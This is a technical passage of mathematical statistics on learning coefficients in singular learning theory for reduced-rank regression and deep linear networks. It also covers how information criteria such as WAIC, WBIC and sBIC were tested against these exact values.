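The second row is lower than the first by H²/2, which is 4.5, 8, 12.5 and 18 for H = 3, 4, 5 and 6. This difference comes from the symmetry between the layers, because the matrix G that can be inserted between them has H² free entries whatever the true rank is.

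The drop from the second row to λ is 0, 1, 1.5 and 1. It occurs when the true matrix has lower rank than the model allows, so it is zero at H = 3, where the number of hidden units equals the true rank. This drop is much smaller than the one due to the symmetry. Even for the zero matrix with six hidden units, it is 4.5, a quarter of the 18 due to the symmetry.

The distinction matters in practice because statisticians who apply the BIC to reduced-rank regression already correct for the symmetry, usually by taking the dimension of the rank-H set as the parameter count, as Drton and Plummer note. The corrected BIC still over-penalises models with more hidden units than the true rank, which biases the choice towards ranks that are too small.

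### When λ equals half the dimension

When r = H, the theorem gives λ = H(M+N−H)/2, which is half the dimension of the set of rank-H matrices. When r < H, λ is usually lower and never higher. For example, Drton and Plummer tabulate λ for three inputs and five outputs. With two hidden units, half the dimension is 6, and λ is 3, 4.5 and 6 for true ranks 0, 1 and 2. With three hidden units, half the dimension is 7.5, and λ is 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 for true ranks 0 to 3. In both cases, λ equals half the dimension only when r = H.

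There are two kinds of exception, in which λ equals half the dimension even though the network has hidden units to spare:

- The true matrix has the highest rank that an N×M matrix can have. With two inputs, five outputs and three hidden units, a truth of rank 2 gives λ = 5, which is MN/2.
- H + r is at least M + N − 1. This is why the first table has 18 at r = 5 as well as at r = 6. The surplus unit still leaves a trace in θ, which is 2 at r = 5.

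The second exception also covers very wide hidden layers. With six inputs, six outputs and twelve hidden units, half the number of weights is 72, but λ is 18 for every true rank, including zero.

### Why λ never falls as the true rank rises

The formula makes this easy to check, but counting conditions gives a reason. Suppose (A, B) reproduces the true matrix exactly and A has rank j. Three sets of conditions must hold:

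- A has rank j, which takes (H−j)(M−j) conditions.
- Every input direction that A sends to zero must also be one that the true matrix sends to zero. There are M−j such directions, and the true matrix has r independent outputs, so this takes r(M−j) conditions.
- B must give the correct output on the j-dimensional space that A reaches, which takes jN conditions.

Together that makes

D(j) = (H + r − j)(M − j) + jN

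and λ is half the smallest D(j), with j running from r to the smaller of H and M. This is the function C(k) from the proof, with k = j − r and the true rank put back in. It also shows why H and r enter through their sum: a spare hidden unit adds as many conditions as an extra rank in the truth.

Raising r by one adds M−j conditions at every j and removes the lowest j from the range, so the minimum of D cannot decrease. For the 6×6×6 network with a true matrix of zero, D is 36, 31, 28, 27, 28, 31 and 36 as j goes from 0 to 6. The minimum is 27, so λ = 13.5. With true rank 3, j can only be 3, 4, 5 or 6, and D is 36, 34, 34 and 36. The minimum is 34, so λ = 17, and θ = 2 because two values of j attain it.

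At j = 6 the count is 36 whatever the true rank, because A is invertible and B has to match the truth in all 36 entries, as in ordinary regression. This option is always available when H is at least M, so λ cannot exceed MN/2. This also explains why the steps in the first table shrink from 1.5 to zero as λ approaches 18. When the output layer is wide enough, the steps do not shrink this way. In Drton and Plummer's example, each extra rank adds 1.5 with two hidden units and 1 with three.

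### The same matrices, but a lower λ

With six hidden units, BA can be any 6×6 matrix, so the network and ordinary regression can represent the same set of distributions. But when the true matrix has rank 3, λ is 17 for the network and 18 for ordinary regression.

The difference comes from how much prior probability each model puts near the truth. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2011), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Matrix Factorization*, point out that flat priors on A and B do not give a flat prior on their product. The product of two random matrices is far more likely to be near a low-rank matrix than a matrix with 36 independent entries is. Halving the permitted distance from the zero matrix divides the prior probability by about 2²⁷ for the network and by 2³⁶ for ordinary regression. Halving the permitted distance from a rank-6 matrix divides it by 2³⁶ for both, so the two models have the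 same λ there.

The effect appears in the smallest network, which has one weight in each layer. If the weights a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, their product u has density ½ log(1/|u|), which is infinite at u = 0. This logarithmic peak is too weak to change λ from 1/2, the value for one free parameter, but it raises θ from 1 to 2.

Nakajima and Sugiyama attribute the extra weight near zero to the difference between a flat prior and the Jeffreys prior, whose effect does not depend on how one parametrises the model. For the product ab, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to √(a² + b²), which vanishes at the origin. For a single free parameter u, the Jeffreys prior is flat. The two models give the same Bayesian estimate, with no pull towards zero, when each uses its own Jeffreys prior.

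The blow-up a = u, b = uv confirms this for the learning coefficient. K becomes u⁴v², and the prior and the volume element together contribute u². The candidates for λ are therefore 3/4 from u and 1/2 from v, so λ = 1/2 and θ = 1, as for one free parameter. With the flat prior, both candidates were 1/2. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the parametrisation and the prior as well as on the set of distributions.

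### Five hundred observations

The table below gives the complexity part of the free energy, without the bounded remainder, and the leading term of the generalisation error for true rank 3 at n = 500, where log n is 6.21 and log log n is 1.83. The rows that do not use λ replace it with the corresponding count and set θ = 1.

| Hidden units H | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy, from λ and θ | 83.9 | 91.4 | 99.4 | 103.8 |
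| Free energy, from the rank-H dimension | 83.9 | 99.4 | 108.8 | 111.9 |
| Free energy, from the number of weights | 111.9 | 149.2 | 186.4 | 223.7 |
| Generalisation error, from λ | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Generalisation error, from the rank-H dimension | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Generalisation error, from the number of weights | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.072 |

The raw weight count gives a poor estimate of prediction error. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* simulated networks of these sizes and found an average error of 0.035 for the one with six hidden units, about half the value expected from its 72 weights.

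The gap between λ and the dimension count matters more for comparing models than for prediction. The six-unit network's expected error is only 0.002 lower than that of ordinary regression, a reduction of about 6 per cent. Its free energy is lower by 8.0, which corresponds to a marginal likelihood roughly 3,000 times as large if the bounded remainders are similar. As n grows, the reduction in error shrinks like 1/n, while the reduction in free energy grows like log n. Both reductions are larger at n = 500 when the true matrix is zero. The expected error then falls from 0.036 to 0.027, and the free energy falls by 28.

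### Maximum likelihood moves the other way

These gains apply to Bayesian learning, which averages over the posterior. Maximum likelihood picks the single best-fitting matrix, and a surplus hidden unit makes it perform worse. Fukumizu (1999), in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases*, proved that the expected error of maximum likelihood is then larger than the usual asymptotic value, by an amount that depends on the target's rank.

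When the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, an unrestricted least-squares fit returns the true matrix plus noise of size 1/√n in each entry. Maximum likelihood with H hidden units keeps the H largest singular components of that noisy matrix. If the true matrix has rank r, then r of these components carry signal, and the remaining H − r are the largest of those that contain only noise.

In a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, if the true map has rank 1, the model is regular apart from the rescaling of the two layers, and maximum likelihood and Bayesian prediction both have an expected error of 1.5/n. If the true map is zero, maximum likelihood keeps the largest singular component of a 2×2 noise matrix. For independent standard normal entries, the expected square of the largest singular value is 2 + π/2, or about 3.57, while the expected sum of both squared singular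 values is 4. The expected error of maximum likelihood is half of 3.57 divided by n, so it rises from 1.5/n to 1.79/n, while the Bayesian error falls to 1/n.

The same 2×2 block of noise appears in the 6×6 model with H = 5 and r = 4. The Bayesian coefficient there is 17, half the dimension is 17.5, and the maximum likelihood coefficient is 17.79. With six hidden units the rank is unrestricted, so maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares and its error is 18/n at every true rank.

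Using the posterior's peak under a flat prior would not help either, because the gain comes from averaging over the posterior. Nakajima and Sugiyama show that the peak coincides with the maximum likelihood solution if the prior on even one of the two matrices is flat.

Stopping gradient descent early can reduce the error when the network has surplus hidden units. In *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu (1998) trained the network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, and averaged the error over 100 simulated data sets. When the hidden unit was surplus, the error reached a minimum partway through training and then rose to the maximum likelihood value. The error did not rise this way when the unit was needed. Fukumizu's longer 1999 paper, *Learning in neural networks and an integrable system*, repeats the experiment with five inputs, three hidden units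 and five outputs, and reports a stronger rise for targets of lower rank.

Fukumizu's analysis of the training equations explains the minimum. The signal components settle at a rate proportional to n, but training separates the strongest noise component from the next strongest only at a rate proportional to √n. After the signal settles and before the noise components separate, the surplus part of BA is smaller than it will be at the end, so the network is temporarily closer to the truth. The argument assumes large initial weights and far more data than parameters. Taking advantage of the minimum also requires knowing when to stop training.

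### Variational Bayes

Exact posterior averages are expensive to compute. Variational Bayes replaces the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form, here one in which A and B are independent. Nakajima and Watanabe (2007), in *Variational Bayes Solution of Linear Neural Networks and Its Generalization Performance*, proved that for large samples this amounts to positive-part James–Stein shrinkage, a classical rule that pulls noisy estimates towards zero. In the flat-prior limit, Nakajima and Sugiyama's version of the rule multiplies each singular value γ of the least-squares matrix by

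1 − max(M, N)/(nγ²)

and sets it to zero if this factor is negative. A component no stronger than typical noise therefore disappears, and a strong one hardly changes. *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in an Empirical Bayes Approach* derives a shrinkage rule of the same type for a method that treats some of the weights as hyperparameters.

The shrinkage is stronger than that of exact Bayesian averaging. Nakajima and Sugiyama computed both for a product of two single weights, with nearly flat priors and one observation V of the product with unit noise:

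| Observed V | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exact Bayes | 0.92 | 1.93 | 2.95 |
| Variational Bayes | 0 | 1.5 | 2.67 |

This can be an advantage for a redundant network. In the network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, with a true matrix of zero, averaging the rule over the distribution of the largest singular value gives an expected error of about 0.59/n, compared with 1/n for exact Bayes and 1.79/n for maximum likelihood. Bayesian prediction is optimal on average over truths drawn from the prior, so variational Bayes can still do better when the true matrix is zero. It does worse when the true matrix is small but nonzero, as the estimate of 0 for V = 1 suggests.

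Variational Bayes predicts well in these networks, but its free energy overstates their complexity. The variational free energy exceeds the exact one by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the approximation to the true posterior, and here the excess grows with log n. A distribution that treats A and B as independent cannot spread along the curved set of pairs (GA, BG⁻¹), because moving along it requires A and B to change together. The posterior widths in Nakajima and Sugiyama's equations imply that each component that carries signal contributes (M+N)/2 to the coefficient of log n, and each surplus component contributes half the smaller of M and N. At H = r, the coefficient is therefore half the weight count. For the 6×6 model with true rank 3, the coefficients are 18, 21, 24 and 27 for three to six hidden units, while λ is 13.5, 15, 16 and 17.

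## Reduced-rank regression as a test for information criteria (2007 to 2024)

An information criterion is a score, computed from data, for choosing between models. The criteria that grew out of singular learning theory are meant for cases in which the true distribution, and therefore λ, is unknown. Checking such a criterion requires a singular model with a known λ. From 2007 to 2024, statisticians used the 2005 formula for reduced-rank regression as the correct value and compared it with averages over samples from the whole posterior.

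Testing has since moved to deeper networks and to estimators that sample only near one chosen parameter, but *Dead Directions* (2026) still describes reduced-rank regression as the standard benchmark for its kind of test. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) proposes exact values for two-parameter models as a further way to calibrate estimators that rely on sampling.

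Reduced-rank regression suited tests of information criteria because the formula for its learning coefficient covers every size and rank. An experimenter can make the problem more or less singular by changing the true rank r, without changing the model. Sampling also takes little computation. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood depends on the data only through the second moments of the inputs and outputs, so each step of a sampler needs only a few small matrix products, however large n is.

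### WAIC and the equations of state

All the sampling methods below use a tempered posterior, with density proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)), where β is the inverse temperature. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β spreads it out. ⟨·⟩_β denotes an average over this distribution.

*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* compares two ways of predicting. Bayes prediction averages the densities p(x|w) over the posterior, while Gibbs prediction draws a single w from it. Each has a training error on the n observations (B_t and G_t) and a generalisation error on new data (B_g and G_g). Watanabe proved that, in expectation and up to terms smaller than 1/n,

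B_g − B_t = G_g − G_t = 2β(G_t − B_t)

These are the equations of state. They hold for any model, truth and prior that meet the theory's technical conditions, whatever the singularities. The right-hand side contains only training errors, so the data alone are enough to estimate the generalisation error. This gives the widely applicable information criterion:

WAIC = T_n + 2β(⟨L_n⟩_β − T_n)

Here T_n is the training loss of the Bayes prediction, the sample average of −log⟨p(X_i|w)⟩_β. The formula does not contain λ, but at β = 1 the expected generalisation error is λ/n to leading order, so the exact value of λ provides a check in that case.

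The test used six inputs, six outputs, true rank 3, noise with standard deviation 0.1 and n = 500. For each H from 1 to 6, a Metropolis sampler, which proposes random steps and accepts or rejects them, collected 2,000 parameters over 400,000 steps. The two measured rows below are averages over 25 data sets. WAIC is shown after subtracting the sample entropy L_n(w_0).

| Hidden units H | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
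|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact λ/n | 0.0270 | 0.0300 | 0.0320 | 0.0340 |
| Measured generalisation error | 0.0284 | 0.0308 | 0.0330 | 0.0350 |
| WAIC − L_n(w_0) | 0.0251 | 0.0272 | 0.0302 | 0.0314 |

With one or two hidden units, the network cannot represent the true distribution, so λ/n does not apply. WAIC was still close to the error, at 6.21 against 6.22 with one unit and 2.99 against 3.01 with two.

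In every column, the measured generalisation error is slightly above the exact value and WAIC is below it. A corollary in the same paper explains this. At β = 1, the generalisation error and WAIC − L_n(w_0) add up to nearly 2λ/n on each data set, not just on average. So when WAIC is too low, the generalisation error is too high by about the same amount. Averaging the two cancels these fluctuations, and multiplying the average by n = 500 gives λ ≈ 13.4, 14.5, 15.8 and 16.6, compared with exact values of 13.5, 15, 16 and 17. This works only in simulations, because computing the generalisation error requires the true distribution.

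The experiment supports WAIC as an estimate of the average error, but it is weaker evidence that WAIC can pick the right H from one data set. The standard deviation of WAIC across data sets was between 0.007 and 0.010, while the exact errors of neighbouring models differ by only 0.002 or 0.003.

### WBIC and the temperature relation

WAIC estimates prediction error. To estimate the free energy, note that the derivative of −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw with respect to β is n⟨L_n⟩_β. The free energy is therefore the integral of n⟨L_n⟩_β from β = 0 to β = 1. One can compute it by sampling at many temperatures, at great cost. But n⟨L_n⟩_β falls steadily as β rises, so it equals the integral at exactly one β. Watanabe proved that this value approaches 1/log n and defined the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion accordingly:

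WBIC = n⟨L_n⟩_β  with  β = 1/log n

The volume law for λ shows where this temperature comes from. With nβ in place of n, the integral behind the free energy is about a constant times (nβ)^(−λ) (log nβ)^(θ−1). Taking minus the derivative of its logarithm with respect to β gives

n⟨K⟩_β ≈ λ/β − (θ−1)/(β log(nβ))

To leading order, then, the average excess loss is λ times the temperature 1/β. At β = 1/log n it is λ log n, which is the penalty in the free energy. The random difference between K_n and K does not change this leading term, so K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w_0) can take the place of K. Solving for λ,

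λ ≈ nβ(⟨L_n⟩_β − L_n(w_0))  with  β = 1/log n

The later localised estimators start from this relation. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) applied it to neural networks, with λ as the rise in expected total loss per unit of temperature. A network with a small λ loses little accuracy when a higher temperature makes its parameters vary more.

Estimating λ this way requires a high temperature. By the 2007 results, the expected value of n(⟨L_n⟩_β − L_n(w_0)) is λ/β − ν, where ν is the singular fluctuation, which is defined from the posterior variance of each observation's log-likelihood. In a regular model ν = λ = d/2, so at β = 1 the two terms cancel and the estimate of λ would be zero. Raising the temperature makes λ/β grow while ν stays bounded. The estimate of λ still has a bias of βν, or ν/log n, which shrinks very slowly.

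Watanabe tested WBIC on the same sizes as before (M = N = 6, r = 3 and n = 500), this time with 100 data sets and 250,000 Metropolis steps for each. WBIC was lowest at the true rank, H = 3, for all 100 data sets.

Watanabe also estimated λ from the same runs. Because L_n(w_0) is unknown in practice, he used a formula that doesn't require it: the difference between n⟨L_n⟩_β at β = 1/log n and at β = 1.5/log n, divided by the difference between the two temperatures. He computed the second average by reweighting the samples from the first, so one run was enough. The bottom row of the table shows the estimates obtained by applying the one-temperature relation to the published WBIC averages, with the true L_n(w_0) as the baseline.

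| Hidden units H | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact λ | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Two temperatures, average | 5.50 | 9.93 | 13.44 | 14.69 | 15.74 | 16.53 |
| Two temperatures, standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| One temperature, true baseline | – | – | 11.4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 14.1 |

For H = 1 and 2, the exact values are half the dimension of the set of rank-H matrices, because the best approximation to the truth then has full rank H.

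The two-temperature estimates are accurate to within 3 per cent. Their shortfalls at H = 4, 5 and 6 are too large to be due to chance, since the standard errors are below 0.09. Watanabe attributed the shortfalls to lower-order terms, including the log log n term when θ = 2. From the expression for n⟨K⟩_β above, the effect of θ = 2 is about −0.27 at these temperatures, which accounts for most of the shortfall at H = 4 and a little over half at H = 6.

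The one-temperature values are about 15 per cent low because of a bias that depends on ν. At H = 3 the model is regular apart from the symmetry between layers, so ν = λ = 13.5 and the expected estimate is 13.5 − 13.5/6.21 = 11.3. Measuring the loss from the best-fitting matrix instead of the true one removes most of this bias. On average the best fit lowers nL_n by 13.5 at H = 3 and by 18 at H = 6, which raises the estimates to 13.6 and 17.0. Watanabe warns against this substitution in singular models generally, because the best fit can lower the training loss by far more than d/2.

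The same ν affects WBIC as an estimate of the free energy. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) found that WBIC generally performs adequately with informative priors but can systematically overestimate the marginal likelihood, particularly in small samples. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) traced the overestimation to the constant ν and proposed estimating and removing it. For two ordinary regressions on 42 measurements of pine wood, this correction cut the error in the log marginal likelihood from 2.04 to 0.03 in one and from 2.38 to 0.87 in the other.

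Reduced-rank regression is also an easy case for WBIC. In general, WBIC has a random error that grows like √(log n). Watanabe showed that this error vanishes if, after the resolution of singularities, every relevant patch has at least one coordinate u_j that determines λ and enters K as u_j^(2k_j) with k_j odd. The contributions from the positive and negative sides of that coordinate then cancel. In reduced-rank regression every coordinate that determines λ has k_j = 1, so the condition always holds. Good results on this model therefore do not show how WBIC behaves when the random error remains.

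### A penalty that depends on the unknown rank

Drton and Plummer used the exact values in their singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC). It requires only the maximum likelihood of each candidate model, with no posterior sampling.

Let λ_Hr and θ_Hr be the exact values for H hidden units and true rank r. If r were known, one could approximate the marginal likelihood of the model with H hidden units by

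L_Hr = (maximum likelihood with H hidden units) × (log n)^(θ_Hr − 1) / n^(λ_Hr)

But r is what one is trying to find. Estimating it from the fitted matrix does not help, because a fit with H hidden units has rank H with probability one, whatever the true rank. One would always use λ_HH, which is half the dimension of the set of rank-H matrices, and the criterion would reduce to ordinary BIC.

Drton and Plummer instead average L_Hr over all ranks r from 0 to H, weighting each rank by the marginal likelihood of the model with r hidden units. Those weights are unknown too, so they put the approximations themselves in their place:

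L_H = (L_H0 L_0 + L_H1 L_1 + ··· + L_HH L_H) / (L_0 + L_1 + ··· + L_H)

The unknown L_H appears on both sides, but the system can be solved from the smallest model upwards. L_0 equals L_00, and each later equation is a quadratic in L_H with exactly one positive solution. The criterion is sBIC = log L_H, and the model with the highest value is selected.

A small example with three inputs, five outputs and n = 100 shows how the averaging makes the penalty depend on the data. It compares the zero matrix with a network of one hidden unit. The exact values λ_10 = 3/2 and λ_11 = 7/2 give penalty factors of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. The likelihood of the zero matrix is scaled to 1. If the hidden unit makes the data ten times as likely, the quadratic gives L_1 = 0.0099, which is close to 10 × 10⁻³, so the model gets the milder penalty for a true rank of 0. If the hidden unit makes the data 10¹⁵ times as likely,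 L_1 is almost exactly 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁷, so the model gets the full penalty for a true rank of 1.

Drton and Plummer describe their system of equations as a heuristic, but they proved that sBIC selects the smallest correct model with probability tending to one and that, for correct models, it stays within a bounded distance of the log marginal likelihood. The selection result does not depend on the exact λ, since any numbers with the right ordering would do, and ordinary BIC is also consistent. But the exact values can improve performance at moderate sample sizes.

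The simulation used 15 inputs, 10 outputs and random matrices of rank 5 with singular values 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with 200 repetitions at each sample size. At n = 300, sBIC selected rank 5 in the vast majority of repetitions, while BIC selected rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. At n = 1,000, both selected rank 5 in nearly every repetition, except that sBIC selected rank 6 twice and BIC selected rank 4 twice.

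The learning coefficients account for the difference. At n = 300, the weakest component of the signal raises the log-likelihood by roughly 300 × 0.4²/2 = 24, plus a contribution from noise. The BIC penalty is half the dimension times log n. Half the dimension is 42 for rank 4 and 50 for rank 5, so BIC includes the fifth component only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 8 log n, or 46. In sBIC, as long as rank 4 carries most of the weight, the penalty for five hidden units uses λ_54 = 45, which lowers the threshold to about 3 log n, or 17. At n = 1,000, the signal raises the log-likelihood by about 80 and the BIC threshold is 55, so BIC also includes the fifth component.

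Drton and Plummer also ran WBIC, whose choices varied more, but they did not present the comparison as fair. They had adapted Watanabe's code with its default prior and thought a better prior would improve the results. Their sampler also took only 11,000 steps, a small fraction of the number in Watanabe's experiment, even though their model was larger.

### Estimating λ from a variance

sBIC needs a λ for every pair of H and r. For models without exact values, Imai proposed estimating them by simulation. Differentiate the relation n⟨L_n⟩_β ≈ nL_n(w_0) + λ/β with respect to β. The left side becomes minus the posterior variance of nL_n, and the right side becomes −λ/β². Hence

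λ ≈ β² Var_β(nL_n)  with  β = 1/log n

This estimate does not use the baseline L_n(w_0), needs only one run of the sampler, and cannot be negative. It is the limit of the two-temperature estimate as the two temperatures approach each other.

Imai tested the formula on a grid of ranks. Each entry below is an average over 100 simulated data sets, with the exact λ in brackets. The exact values match those of the 6×6 network. The sample size is 10,000 in Imai's text but 2,000 in the table's caption.

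| | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 5.50 (5.5) | | | | |
| H = 2 | 7.91 (8) | 10.01 (10) | | | |
| H = 3 | 9.92 (10) | 11.75 (12) | 13.49 (13.5) | | |
| H = 4 | 11.75 (12) | 13.30 (13.5) | 14.79 (15) | 16.02 (16) | |
| H = 5 | 13.32 (13.5) | 14.65 (15) | 15.81 (16) | 16.79 (17) | 17.35 (17.5) |

This is the most thorough of these tests, because it varies the true rank as well as the model. The estimates are within 0.02 of the exact value when H = r, except at H = 5. When the model has surplus hidden units, the estimates are always too low, by up to 0.35. A multiplicity of 2 explains part of this, but three of the four surplus cases with θ = 1 are also about 0.2 too low, so other lower-order terms or imperfect sampling must contribute.

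For a mixture of two normal distributions with an exact λ of 0.75, Imai also compared the variance formula with the two-temperature method. At n = 1,000, the variance formula averaged 0.764. The two-temperature method gave 0.777 with separate runs at β = 1/log n and 2/log n, but 1.026 with the reweighting shortcut. Watanabe's good results with the shortcut on reduced-rank regression evidently do not carry over to every model.

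Putting the estimated values into sBIC gives a criterion that Imai called WsBIC. Each λ_Hr is estimated from data simulated at a chosen rank r, so the estimation does not reintroduce the circularity. In 200 simulations at each of n = 10, 20 and 50, WsBIC performed much like sBIC with exact values, and both did better than WBIC.

### The LS criterion

Liu and Suzuki combined parts of the earlier criteria. Theirs is named LS, for learning under singularity:

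LS = nT_n + λ log n

T_n is the Bayes training loss from WAIC. It replaces sBIC's maximum likelihood, which may not exist or may be hard to compute in a singular model. If no exact λ is available, the two-temperature estimate is used instead.

Their only reduced-rank test is the case described earlier, with M = 3, N = 4, H = 3 and r = 3. The estimate of λ was 6.329, about 5 per cent above the exact value of 6. The case has no surplus hidden units, so it doesn't test the kind of singularity these criteria were designed for.

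It also cannot show the advantage that Liu and Suzuki claim for LS when λ is known, which is that LS lacks WBIC's random error of order √(log n), because that error is zero in reduced-rank regression.

The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. WBIC was 212.6 at β = 3/log n and 210.7 at β = 10/log n, a gap of 2.0. With λ = 6, the gap should be 6 × (1/3 − 1/10) × log n, which is 6.4 for 100 observations and matches 2.0 only for a sample of about four. Liu and Suzuki do not state the sample size, and the code in their appendix fits Student-t noise with two extra parameters, whereas the exact formula assumes Gaussian noise. The figure of 6.329 is therefore weak evidence for the estimator, much weaker than Watanabe's or Imai's tables.

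### Limits of the tests

The networks were tiny. Watanabe's largest had 72 weights and needed a quarter of a million sampling steps per data set, though each step took little computation. The accuracy of the estimates also depends on log n, so increasing the sample from 500 to 500,000 observations only roughly halves a bias of ν/log n.

In almost all of these tests, the model could represent the true distribution, including its Gaussian noise. The exceptions are Watanabe's cases with H = 1 and 2, where the model's rank is lower than the true matrix's, but such a fit is regular apart from the symmetry between layers. None of the reduced-rank tests combined a true distribution outside the model with a singular set of best parameters. In that combination, the theory's assumption of relatively finite variance can fail.

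These formulas average over the entire posterior, so the sampler has to reach the parameters with the smallest exponent and visit them in proportion to their volume. This is feasible with a few dozen weights. In a large network, a sampler that starts from a trained parameter is likely to stay near it, so its average reflects the local geometry and can give a higher value than the global λ.

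## The extension to any number of layers (2024)

For nearly two decades, the exact formula covered only networks with one hidden layer. In January 2024, the journal *Neural Networks* published Aoyagi's *Consideration on the learning efficiency of multiple-layered neural networks with linear units*, which gives λ and θ for every depth. In the grant report *機械学習理論における特異空間の幾何学的構造とその応用*, available in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, Aoyagi calls this the first result for the multilayer case. Under the same assumptions as before, λ and θ depend only on the layer widths d_0, ..., d_L and the true rank r.

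### The procedure

1. Subtract r from every width and sort the resulting reduced widths, so that m_0 ≤ m_1 ≤ ... ≤ m_L.
2. Find the active set. Start with the two narrowest layers. Write ℓ+1 for the number of layers in the set and S for the sum of their reduced widths, so that ℓ = 1 and S = m_0 + m_1 at the start. If the next layer's reduced width is at most S/ℓ, add it, update S and ℓ, and try the next one. Stop at the first layer that is wider than S/ℓ.
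3. Let M* be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − (M*−1)ℓ. This a is always between 1 and ℓ.
4. Then

λ = r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2 + a(ℓ−a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − (sum of squares of the active set)/4

θ = a(ℓ−a) + 1

Aoyagi defines the active set by inequalities instead of a search. Every layer in the set must have a reduced width of at most S/ℓ, and every layer outside it must have a reduced width greater than S/ℓ. The search finds the same set because it tries layers from narrowest to widest, and S/ℓ never rises as layers join. Layers of equal width are either all in the set or all outside it.

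In the original paper, Aoyagi numbers the layers from the output end, so H^(1) is the output width (d_L here), H^(L+1) is the input width (d_0 here), and the matrix A^(1) acts last.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi work an example with reduced widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13 and r = 0. The first two layers give S/ℓ = 14, so the layer of width 8 joins. The threshold is now 22/2 = 11, and the layer of width 9 joins. That lowers the threshold to 31/3, or about 10.3, and the layer of width 12 stays out. The active set is therefore 7, 7, 8, 9, with ℓ = 3 and S = 31. Rounding up gives M* = 11, and a = 31 − 30 = 1. So

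λ = 2/12 + 961/12 − (49 + 49 + 64 + 81)/4 = 80.25 − 60.75 = 19.5

and θ = 1 × 2 + 1 = 3. With the layers in this order the network has 441 weights, so half the parameter count is 220.5, more than eleven times λ.

The true rank r has to be subtracted from each layer width before one chooses the active set. For a network with six inputs, eleven hidden units, six outputs and r = 4, the reduced widths are 2, 7 and 2. Since 7 is more than 2 + 2, the active set excludes the hidden layer, and λ = 18. With the original widths, the active set would include the hidden layer, because 11 is less than 6 + 6, and the formula would give an incorrect value of 17.

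### The same formula as a levelling rule

The formula is easier to remember, and to compute by hand, in another form. Take the m_0 units of the narrowest layer and hand them out one at a time to the other L layers, each time to whichever is then narrowest. Call the new widths y_1, ..., y_L. Then

λ = r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2 + ¼ (y_1² + ··· + y_L² − m_0² − m_1² − ··· − m_L²)

It works like pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The low parts fill to a common level, S/ℓ, and the parts above it stay dry. Because the units are whole, a of the ℓ layers end at M* and the other ℓ−a at M*−1. The squares of these numbers sum to S²/ℓ + a(ℓ−a)/ℓ, which recovers the terms of the theorem. A layer outside the active set receives nothing, so its square appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels.

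In the example, seven units are added to layers of width 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13. Three units raise the first three layers to 9, three more raise them to 10, and the last raises one of them to 11. Subtracting 243 from the sum of the squares of these three widths gives 121 + 100 + 100 − 243 = 78, and a quarter of that is 19.5.

The term a(ℓ−a)/(4ℓ) is thus the cost of rounding. In the 2005 theorem it was the extra 1/8 for odd sums.

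Setting L = 2 recovers that theorem. If the largest of the three reduced widths is at most the sum of the other two, all three are active and ℓ = 2. For even S, a is 2 and the rounding term is zero. For odd S, a is 1, which gives the extra 1/8 and θ = 2. The rest is S²/8 minus a quarter of the sum of squares, which expands to the earlier symmetric expression. In the three lopsided cases, where the largest reduced width exceeds the sum of the other two, only those two are active, and λ is half their product plus the contribution of the true rank. With L = 1, the formula gives d_0d_1/2, the value for ordinary regression.

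If r equals one of the widths, then m_0 = 0, so λ = r(d_0 + d_L − r)/2 and θ = 1 at every depth.

### How the blow-ups extend

The argument given earlier for two layers extends in outline as follows.

The true matrix comes off one layer at a time. As before, an invertible matrix G_1 turns the first r columns of W_1 into an identity block with zeros below it. Its inverse goes into W_2, whose first r columns must then be independent too, and the step repeats. Each of the first L−1 matrices ends up as

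[ I, P_j ; 0, Q_j ]

and the last one as [ R, V ; T, U ]. In the product, the upper right block contains the sum P_1 + P_2Q_1 + P_3Q_2Q_1 + ···, plus a term in V. That whole block can serve as a coordinate in place of P_1, so P_2, P_3 and the later ones drop out of K. What remains is r(d_0 + d_L − r) plain coordinates and the product UQ_(L−1)···Q_1. This is why the first term of λ contains the input and output widths but no hidden ones.

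The remaining problem is a product of L matrices with the reduced widths and a true matrix of zero, and the origin is again the point to resolve. Gaussian elimination on W_1, with a blow-up before each pivot, turns it into a diagonal matrix with entries t_1, t_1t_2, t_1t_2t_3 and so on. The row operations are absorbed into W_2, and the rule about ideals removes the column operations. With two layers, the remaining generators are these monomials times single entries of W_2, so the resolution is nearly complete. With three layers, W_3 still multiplies each column of W_2, so we eliminate again, now on a matrix whose columns carry different monomial factors. Deciding which entry is largest takes extra blow-ups, but the matrix keeps its form. After L−1 rounds, K is a sum of squared monomials in every patch, and further, purely combinatorial blow-ups can finish the resolution.

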